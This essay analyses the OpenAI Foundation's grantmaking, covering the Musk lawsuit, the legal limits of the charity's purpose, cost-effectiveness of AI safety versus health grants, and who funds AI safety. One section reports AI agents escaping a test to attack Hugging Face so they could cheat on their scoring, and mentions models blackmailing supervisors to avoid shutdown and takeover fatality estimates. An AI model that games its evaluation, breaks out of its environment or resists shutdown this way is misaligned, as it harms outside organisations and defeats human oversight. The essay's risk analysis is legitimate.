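Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later claimed that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning it into a commercial business. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because they were filed too late, and that neither she nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose.

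Musk had three years to sue, so the case depended on when that period began. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* describes both sides' arguments. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk said the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profit. The judge had twice refused to end the case early on this point because the relevant facts were disputed.

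The jury never reached OpenAI's second defense. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public (2026). Her argument is close to the rule in *Denckla*, under which an unconditional gift becomes the corporation's own property for use within its purposes. Even if Eddy was right about Musk, the purpose clause would still bind OpenAI, and the attorneys general could enforce it without showing that any donor had set conditions.

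The case was about OpenAI's shift to commercial business, so even a victory for Musk might have revealed little about how to divide grants between safety and health, though it could have changed how much money the Foundation had to give. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit. A ruling on the merits would also have been the first judicial interpretation of what OpenAI's purpose requires. Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) described such a ruling as potentially landmark and said the verdict had avoided it.

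Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). An appeal would probably first address the deadline for suing. The verdict doesn't protect future grants, since a new grant outside the charity's purpose would presumably have its own deadline.

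### Which grants look safe

No court has interpreted OpenAI's current purpose clause, so sorting grants involves some guesswork. The table assumes that judges would read the clause in the ordinary way, accept today's AI as a step toward AGI, and follow the cases above.

| Grant | Inside the purpose? | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and independent testing | Almost certainly | Private benefit, if only the company can use the results |
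| AI governance research | Almost certainly | Lobbying can't be a substantial part of the Foundation's work |
| Alzheimer's datasets for AI, or farm forecasts | Probably | They use AI that falls well short of AGI |
| Help for workers who lose jobs to AI | Probably | It would fit the 2015 clause poorly |
| Unrestricted grants to local nonprofits | Doubtful on a strict reading | Recipients don't have to do anything related to AI |
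| Malaria nets | Doubtful, and the hardest to defend | The only link to AI is where the money came from |

The Foundation's large programs all fall in the first four rows. Its People-First grants are more exposed to a legal challenge because they are unrestricted. The Foundation could strengthen its position by asking each recipient to explain how the grant helps people cope with AI. A lawsuit seems unlikely, though, because the grants are a small part of the budget and an attorney general would have little to gain from taking money away from food banks and youth groups.

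The Foundation would take a greater legal risk if it spent billions of dollars on malaria nets. Because the cause is unconnected to AI, the spending would give an attorney general a reason to act, and the directors couldn't defend it by citing the nets' excellent record of saving lives. They could amend the certificate first, but *Holt* suggests that the money the Foundation already holds might stay bound to the old purpose.

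An attorney general who suspected a diversion could start by asking questions, which California's office can do at its twice-yearly meetings with members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the office could ask a court to stop a grant before the Foundation paid it, or to cancel an agreement that had no proper charitable basis. In the hospital case, for example, the courts invalidated the nonprofit's agreement to pay $200 a month to every elderly nun in the religious order that had staffed it, including nuns who had never worked there.

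An attorney general probably couldn't get a court to order the Foundation to spend half its money on safety, because the court would then be choosing among lawful grants. Attorneys general might achieve more by bargaining. In 2025 those of California and Delaware obtained detailed safety commitments about the company without winning a lawsuit, because OpenAI wanted to complete its restructuring without their opposition. They could ask for a minimum safety budget the next time OpenAI needs their cooperation. Under *Oberly*, if no independent director has approved a deal between the Foundation and the company, Delaware's attorney general in effect approves it for the public by not challenging it.

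## How the expected benefits of the causes compare

Since the law mostly leaves the choice of causes to the directors, the question becomes which grants would do the most good. A grant's expected benefit depends on the size of the problem ($S$), the fraction of it that the money can be expected to remove ($r$), and the chance that someone else would have paid for the same work anyway ($w$):

$$\text{expected benefit} = S \times r \times (1 - w).$$

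AI safety has by far the largest $S$ if expert estimates of the danger are even roughly right. Cheap health programs in poor countries have the best-measured $r$. People who favor one over the other disagree mostly about $r$ for AI safety, which nobody has measured.

### How large the danger is

Paul Christiano estimated a 15% risk of catastrophic loss of control over three years, and a 4% risk over the next year alone. Chivers (2026) quoted the warning on 10 September in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The two figures imply that the risk rises to about 6% in each of the second and third years. Christiano called the numbers subjective beliefs and didn't claim they came from a model. They depend heavily on how soon AI can do AI research without people, which he thinks could take anywhere from several months to several years.

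Some people inside AI companies give similar or higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade says that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented among them.

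The research group AI Impacts surveyed a much wider sample in December 2024. It asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026.

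People often misquote the 10%. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, described it as the chance that the technology "kills us all". But the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair criticism of the experts' reliability, but it matters less for a funder than it seems to, because even a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

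The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The wording of questions also affects the answers. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

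Estimates depend even more on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or disempowerment between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In 2023, published researchers gave a median of 5% for nearly the same question. Selection can also bias estimates downward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

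Other experts expect slower progress or less danger. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, LEAP, expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a rapid-progress scenario best matches the state of AI. This is a forecast of the panel's opinions, so it isn't quite a 23% chance of rapid progress. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that AI systems that improve their own code don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. Christiano also calls the evidence on this point very uncertain. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover and worries more about a few companies controlling AI.

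Slower AI progress would reduce the risk over the next three years, but it is less clear that it would reduce the risk over the century. If powerful AI is 20 years away, people have more time to make it safe, but they could still fail. A funder who expected slow progress would have more reason to spend gradually, and perhaps to fund health first.

These estimates mostly concern losing control of AI, which might not kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized power, about half of the people alive would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. It argues that keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources such systems would eventually control, so even a slight concern for humans might be enough. Many people could still die in the takeover itself. A reader commenting on the notes put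 the chance that the systems would care even slightly about humans at 15% at most.

With Christiano's 15% and Redwood Research's 50%, the expected number of deaths is 600 million, or about a thousand years of malaria deaths at today's rate. Replacing Christiano's 15% with the 1% from the cautious end of the survey gives 40 million, or about 67 years of malaria deaths. So AI safety has the larger $S$ even if the more worried experts overestimate the risk by a factor of ten or more.

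### What the 2026 incidents add

AI Impacts surveyed its respondents before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat on it, SMARTmania reports.

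The attack shows that AI agents can leave a test environment, coordinate in large numbers and harm an organization unconnected to the test. It also fits Christiano's warning about training agents to earn as much reward as they can. Before 2026, a skeptic could reasonably say that such behavior happened only in artificial experiments.

But the attack was far from a catastrophe. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a better score, and OpenAI was able to contain them. To take control permanently, AI systems would have to hide for much longer, obtain their own computing power and withstand attempts by companies and governments to shut them down. Reports of models that blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid shutdown are weaker evidence, since researchers designed those scenarios.

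How far the attack should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safer one. Take a person who put the risk at 5% before July and thinks the attack was twice as likely in the dangerous world. Their new estimate should be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 2}{0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Someone who thinks any new technology produces failures like this before it becomes safe would put the ratio close to 1 and barely change their mind. The attack might even have reduced the danger by frightening people. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Altman agreed with him.

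In October, after the attack, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that can improve themselves. About 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, and Cybernews's question differed from the one AI Impacts asked, so the result can't show whether the attack changed researchers' minds.

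### What the same money buys in health

GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, has the best-known figures for health. Its *Our Top Charities* gives average costs per life saved for grants from 2022 to 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for encouraging childhood vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets. Saving a life with nets costs far more than the roughly $6 price of a net because most people who receive one would have survived without it. GiveWell also allows for the chance that someone else would have supplied the nets, so its figures already include $w$.

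A billion dollars probably wouldn't save lives at these prices. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), programs outside its top charities received $303 million in 2025, or 71% of the money it directed. That leaves about $124 million for the top charities, and an extra $1 billion would be about eight times that. GiveWell (2021) warned that results per dollar could fall quickly if its funding rose fast, because it pays for the best opportunities first. Results differ even between two of its grants for malaria medicine, which saved lives for an estimated $2,000 each in Burkina Faso and $8,000 each in Chad, where fewer people die of malaria.

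GiveWell's charities are mainly a benchmark here, because malaria nets probably fall outside the Foundation's purpose. Experts think the best charities are about 100 times as cost-effective as the average one, according to Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life*. If the best charities save a life for $5,000, the average charity would need $500,000. The comparison with AI safety depends heavily on where the Foundation's own health grants fall between those two figures.

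The benefits of Alzheimer's research are harder to estimate because the drug it aims to produce doesn't exist yet. At $5,000 per life saved, the $100 million that the Foundation announced for Alzheimer's could instead save 20,000 children. If each lived another 60 years, they would gain 1.2 million years of life in total. If an Alzheimer's drug would give 2 million patients a year one extra healthy year each, making it available about seven months sooner would do as much good as saving the children.

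This looks harder to achieve after allowing for the chance of failure. If the program has a 5% chance of leading to such a drug, it has to bring the drug forward by 12 years when it succeeds. Even 5% might be too high for a single program, given how many Alzheimer's drugs have failed. But a dataset or a blood test for the disease could be useful even if the program never finds a drug.

Failures also make new drugs so expensive. If each candidate cost $100 million to test and 3 in 100 worked, each success would cost about $3.3 billion in trials. AI can help by designing candidates faster or by picking better ones. If clinical trials take 70% of the money and time, as Ruxandra Teslo estimates, an AI that made all the work before trials free and instant would save at most 30%. An AI that doubled the success rate would halve the cost of trials for each working drug.

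AI could therefore help most by picking the drugs that will work, but the evidence for this benefit is also the weakest. AI can predict a protein's shape very well, but that doesn't show whether changing the protein will help a patient. Finding that out still requires a slow trial.

Help for workers mostly raises incomes rather than adding years of life, so comparing it with health programs requires another assumption. Economists often assume that the good a dollar does is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. By that rule, $1 does as much good for a family living on $1,000 a year as $50 does for a worker earning $50,000. If the Foundation's $250 million jobs program led to better policies worth $10 billion to American workers, it would do about as much good as giving very poor families $200 million in cash, which is $50 million less than the program costs. People who think the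 Foundation owes something to workers harmed by AI would reject this way of counting because it ignores debts and fairness.

### The break-even calculation

How much would safety grants have to reduce the risk to match health spending? At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. There are about 8 billion people alive, so $1 billion of safety work does equally well if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by

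$$\frac{200{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000025,$$

which is 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. Against a risk of 15%, that means lowering it to 14.9975%.

Other assumptions change the answer a great deal. Each row of this table changes the basic example in one way:

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to match health (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Basic example: $5,000 a life, and the catastrophe kills everyone | 0.0025 |
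| Loss of control kills half of all people | 0.005 |
| Loss of control kills a tenth of all people | 0.025 |
| Health spending saves a life for $20,000 | 0.0006 |
| Health spending saves a life for $500,000 | 0.000025 |
| Years of life count, with 60 left for a child and 40 for the average person | 0.00375 |
| Years of life count, and safety work only delays the catastrophe by a year | 0.15 |

The last row covers safety research that patches one generation of AI systems but may leave the next just as dangerous. People would gain a year, which is worth a lot, but the research would have to cut the risk 60 times as much as in the basic example. It could still be a very good investment if researchers or governments used the extra year to find a lasting solution.

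The calculation counts only people alive today. If it also counted future generations, preventing extinction would be worth far more and the required cut in risk would be tiny. The case for safety spending doesn't depend on counting them, though, because the 0.0025-point cut required without them already seems small.

This calculation doesn't use the total risk, except that a grant can't remove more risk than there is. If loss of control kills half of all people, $1 billion has to remove one three-thousandth of a 15% risk or one two-hundredth of a 1% risk. If the risk is only 0.1%, the grant has to remove a twentieth of it, which would be hard to do with $1 billion.

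### How much risk a dollar removes

None of this shows whether $1 billion of safety work would cut the risk by 0.0025 percentage points. No experiment could measure the reduction, because the world gets only one attempt at building AGI, and nobody could tell a risk of 15% from one of 14.9975% by observing a single outcome. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on trials that compare children who got medicine with children who didn't.

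The nearest substitute is to break the effect into steps and guess each one. Here are a hopeful and a doubtful set of guesses for spending $1 billion on independent testing, assuming again that the catastrophe would kill everyone:

| Step | Hopeful | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 15% | 1% |
| Share of that risk that better testing could prevent | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that testers find the danger when the company wouldn't have | 20% | 5% |
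| Chance that the company acts on it | 20% | 5% |
| Resulting cut in risk | 0.03 points | 0.000025 points |

Under the hopeful guesses, testing does 12 times as much good as the basic health example. Under the doubtful ones, it does one hundredth as much, the same as a health program that spends $500,000 per life saved. Neither column seems unreasonable to me, though they differ by a factor of 1,200. Only the first row is supported by any survey evidence, and that row accounts for a factor of only 15 in the difference.

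Some evidence could reduce the uncertainty in the other rows. Testers' records might show how often they find serious problems that a company missed, and how often the company then changes or delays the model. Researchers' opinions are less useful. In AI Impacts' survey, 72% wanted more or much more AI safety research, which suggests they think it helps, but that isn't an estimate of what a grant would achieve.

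### Should tiny probabilities direct billions?

Some people would not use any such calculation to guide spending. Philosophers illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However unlikely he is to keep his promise, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Multiplying 8 billion lives by a made-up fraction of a percentage point can seem to justify spending in the same way.

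Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, also objects that people often discuss extinction risk without quantifiable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. She wants rigorous assessment of concrete dangers, such as AI errors in nuclear operations. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and loss of privacy.

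The comparison with the mugger fails in one respect, because the estimated danger isn't tiny. Three quarters of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey put the risk from AI at 1% or more. Their estimates may be wrong, but few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

The objection does have some force for a single grant, though, since its effect may well be tiny. Tiny effects can still be worth pursuing. Wearing a seat belt on one drive is sensible, even though it is very unlikely to save anyone's life. But researchers can count the lives that seat belts save because people have made billions of car journeys. For an AI safety grant, even the direction of the effect can be in doubt.

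When someone compares causes using many rough guesses, the highest estimate is usually too high, because errors helped make it the highest. Directors should lower the hopeful figure for testing before they compare it with GiveWell's. Even if they divided it by ten, it would be 0.003 points, just above the basic break-even point. The estimate for Alzheimer's research needs the same caution, because its 5% chance of success was also a guess.

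### When safety grants do harm

Safety grants can also raise the risk, and the most common worry is that they speed up AI capabilities. Christiano's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback was alignment research, but it also made chatbots much more useful, which helped companies sell them and raise money for more powerful ones. People still disagree about whether the work reduced the risk overall.

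A safety grant can also strengthen a company that later adds to the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, whatever good it did, supported one of the companies now racing to build AGI. Weak safety tests can also do harm if a model passes them and its developer releases it with unwarranted confidence.

Even a fairly good chance of doing harm can wipe out most of the expected benefit. If a $1 billion program has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected cut is

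$$0.6 \times 0.01 - 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.002 \text{ points},$$

which is just short of the 0.0025 needed to match health. Without the chance of harm, the same program would cut the risk by 0.006 points and easily beat it.

Health grants that speed up the use of AI in biology can backfire too, but an Alzheimer's trial or a hepatitis C program is unlikely to. Within AI safety, work on new training methods is the most likely to speed up capabilities, because companies can build those methods into their products. Independent tests and governance research carry less of that risk. A developer might still use a tester's findings to fix a model and release it sooner, so the Foundation would have to consider what each grant lets companies do.

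## How Foundation money could change who funds AI safety

A safety grant adds little if another donor would have paid for the same work. In 2017 that was unlikely, because there was so little money in the field. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million that year. By 2026 charitable funders were planning to give well over $1 billion a year. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, sold shares to the public in November, and its founders and employees could eventually give several times as much as those funders. How much the Foundation's money adds therefore depends on what these other donors fund.

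### Who pays for AI safety now

The most detailed count of AI safety funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where donors fund public project proposals. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses based on public statements, and its 2026 column lists what each funder is likely to give.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
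| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
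| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |
| **Total without the OpenAI Foundation** | **$566 million** | **$1.6 billion** |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate. The Foundation has announced only the $130 million for AI Resilience, which isn't all for AI safety.

Most of the money that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away comes from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

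Longview mainly advises rich donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. About 86% of the fund's 2025 round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

Government spending needs a separate count because it covers staff as well as grants. The UK's AI Security Institute employs researchers and also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities contribute to it, so adding the fund to the table would count some gifts twice. In the United States, the research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on topics such as controlling AI models and understanding how they work.

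Companies rarely publish their internal spending on safety, and the amount would be hard to define. Anthropic says its safety research has commercial value as well as public benefits, so an accountant could classify the same project as safety or product development. If a company had 300 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year including computing, it would spend $300 million a year, more than any funder in the table except Coefficient.

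Companies give outsiders much less. The AI Safety Fund, managed by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, gave 11 grantees a little over $5 million in one round, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now appears to be winding down. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised UK researchers much more, but as computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years.

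### Why the totals differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), a scenario model posted on an online forum, used $220 million for "strict" AI safety in 2025, well under half of the table's total. Even the figures for Coefficient alone differ. Manifund reached $409 million for 2025 by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, while Coefficient's own figure is $351 million. The lists also leave out some grants, including the one to Resolution.

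Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund.

In a year of rapid growth, funders' commitments will be well above what researchers receive, because a funder can count all of a multi-year grant in the year it commits the money. For example, Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, to be spent over two years.

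The Foundation's own totals may also include money it has committed but not yet paid. In October a spokesperson said it had distributed $855 million since March, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). But Manifund notes that in late September Inside Philanthropy reported that the Foundation had approved more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. The spokesperson was therefore probably giving the amount committed.

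The $1.6 billion figure for 2026 could easily be off by a few hundred million dollars, but it is accurate enough to show whether the Foundation would be a small, large or dominant funder.

### What the $25 billion pledge could add

The effect of the $25 billion pledge depends on its split and timetable, which the Foundation hasn't announced. If $r$ is the share for AI Resilience, $m$ is the share of that for model safety, and $T$ is the number of years, then

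$$\text{model safety money per year} = \frac{\$25\text{ billion} \times r \times m}{T}.$$

With an even split over ten years, AI Resilience would get $1.25 billion a year. If model safety got a quarter of that, it would receive about $310 million a year. The table shows the results under different assumptions and compares them with the $1.6 billion that other charitable funders expect to give in 2026.

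| Assumptions | Model safety per year | Foundation's share of all AI safety giving |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, a quarter to model safety, ten years | $313 million | 16% |
| The same over five years | $625 million | 28% |
| The same over 20 years | $156 million | 9% |
| AI Resilience gets 37%, as in 2026 so far | $231 million | 13% |
| Model safety gets only 5% of AI Resilience | $63 million | 4% |
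| Model safety gets half of AI Resilience, five years | $1.25 billion | 44% |
| All $25 billion goes to model safety, ten years | $2.5 billion | 61% |

In the first case, the Foundation would be the second-largest funder, ahead of Longview but far behind Coefficient. In 2025, the same $313 million would have equaled more than half of what everyone else gave. Other funders' expected giving then grew by about $1 billion in one year, more than three times what the Foundation would add. People who began calling AI safety badly underfunded a few years ago may be relying on outdated information.

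The ten-year cases also require the Foundation to give $2.5 billion a year, about seven times what it announced for health and AI Resilience in 2026.

The Foundation could give more than it has pledged, because the pledge is less than a tenth of its stake at the company's November valuation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, suspects that the Foundation will eventually become a private foundation under US tax law, according to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. It would then generally have to pay out 5% of its assets a year, or nearly $14 billion on a stake of $275 billion. An eighth of that for model safety, as in the first case, would be $1.7 billion a year, more than the combined total for all the other funders in the table. Even 3.7%, model safety's share of the 2026 announcements under an equal split of AI Resilience, would be about $500 million a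 year.

### The money coming from Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have promised to give away 80% of that stake, or about $120 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, which would make the promised gifts worth about $140 billion.

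In October the company announced its own gift, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It will get 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above an undisclosed baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At the offer price, 5% of the company was worth about $55 billion counting only existing shares, or about $75 billion including shares that employees have been promised but don't yet own.

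Employees can also pledge shares, which Anthropic matches, and about half of them do, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company says all three sources total roughly 20% of its shares. Subtracting 5% for the fund and 8% for the founders leaves about 7%, or around $100 billion, for employees and matching. This estimate is loose because the 20% figure could be off by a percentage point or two, and because Chuzeville put the employees' pool at $11 billion in one version of the model and $60 billion in another.

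| Source | Value at the offer price | Is it binding? | Does it name AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $55–75 billion | Needs stockholders' approval; further shares are optional | No |
| Founders' pledge | About $120 billion | A public promise, with no reported way to enforce it | No |
| Employee gifts and matching | Perhaps $100 billion | Yes for shares already given to a charity; unclear for the rest | No, individual donors choose |

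The Public Benefit Fund is the least likely of the three to pay for AI safety. Its suggested uses are large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people and help with AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic plans to keep its own safety research inside the business, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. A safety group could receive one of the large donations, but the fund's shares can't be used for lobbying, so some governance work would need other funding.

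Most of this money won't arrive before 2027. The founders and other large holders may have to wait up to 365 days to sell their shares, and most others up to 180, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It also reported that employees could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day. The founders already have some cash because they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares brought in about $1.9 billion.

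### Does the Foundation's safety money still matter?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it wasn't developing AI safely, so at least some of their giving will probably go to AI safety. If they put a tenth of their $120 billion toward it and spent 10% of that each year, AI safety would get $1.2 billion a year, about four times what the Foundation would give in the basic scenario. Berger considers that 10% spending rate plausible for donors who think AI is moving fast.

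Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who studies philanthropy, is more doubtful about the pace. He told Asterisk that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. At 1.5%, the same $12 billion would provide $180 million a year. Reich also worries that advisers will steer new donors into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a working charity. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Both could be right, because many accounts could pay out nothing even if the average is 20%.

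In the main case of Chuzeville's more hopeful model, money available for AI safety jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, with $3.68 billion coming from Anthropic's founders and $3.17 billion from the OpenAI Foundation. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. The founders provide more from a much smaller pool because Chuzeville assumes they give 4.7% of it to AI safety each year, compared with 1.4% for the Foundation. Nobody knows the real percentages. The 2027 figure already looks far too low beside what Coefficient committed in 2026, which is a reason to trust the projected increase more than its timing.

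So far, the Foundation's pledge is the only one of these large promises whose stated purpose includes AI safety. Anthropic's donors might give more to AI safety, or they might prefer to fund work on animal welfare or malaria, or their old universities. Berger said they are a collection of individuals, so he had "basically no idea" how much they would give through Coefficient.

Anthropic's money also can't be relied on to make up for a shortage of Foundation money, because both depend on the price of AI shares. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) called independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If investors lost faith in AI, the Foundation and Anthropic's donors would both have less to give, perhaps just as struggling companies cut their own safety teams. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, fell more than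 11% between early October and Anthropic's first day of trading.

The prospect of Anthropic money is therefore a better reason for the Foundation to leave its 2029 safety budget undecided than to cut its 2027 budget. It can shift later grants to health if the other donors arrive, but if it cuts the 2027 budget and they don't, it can't go back and fund research that people needed in 2027.

### How other donors might respond

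Coefficient says it will keep expanding its AI safety funding as long as it finds work worth backing. If the Foundation funds some of the best projects first, Coefficient may judge the remaining ones too weak and spend the money on something else. It also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so a Foundation grant to an alignment laboratory could indirectly increase spending on those causes.

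This can also work in the other direction. Coefficient funds medical research, and Berger told Semafor's Ben Smith that it is still investing in the field where Jacob Trefethen now leads the Foundation's work (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the Foundation paid for a health dataset that Coefficient had planned to fund, Coefficient could spend that money on AI safety instead. The Foundation's grants may therefore have effects quite different from what they pay for, and counting only the grants would miss those effects.

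If other funders withdraw $d$ dollars from AI safety for each dollar the Foundation gives, the field gains $1 - d$ dollars. In the basic scenario, with $d = 0.5$, AI safety would gain about $156 million a year, and those funders would move the same amount to whatever they like next best.

The value of $d$ can also be negative, meaning that one donor's money brings in more from others. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform, on condition that other funders matched it. The Foundation could make similar offers to Anthropic's new donors, who may have money before they have staff to choose grants.

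Other funders show no sign yet of withdrawing. After the Foundation announced its AI Resilience program in June, Coefficient's funding reached $352 million in August, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main round, more than twice the high end of its estimate. But this is weak evidence while the list of AI Resilience grants remains unpublished, because donors can hardly withdraw from a project in response to Foundation funding they don't know about.

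The Foundation has already drawn a staff member, if not money, away from another funder. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program, joined the Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt's website still listed no successor and the program had announced no awards from any of its three 2026 calls for proposals, although nothing shows that his departure caused the delay. Good grantmakers are scarce, so a rich new funder that hires them can slow other funders down even while total funding grows.

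### What one very large funder does to a field

AI safety already depends heavily on one funder. Coefficient provided 72% of the table's total for 2025 and expects to provide 62% in 2026, not counting the Foundation. Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. It directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and just over $200 million of that came from other donors, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Tuna said she and Moskovitz are approaching a rate of giving that would use up their fortune, according to Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy.

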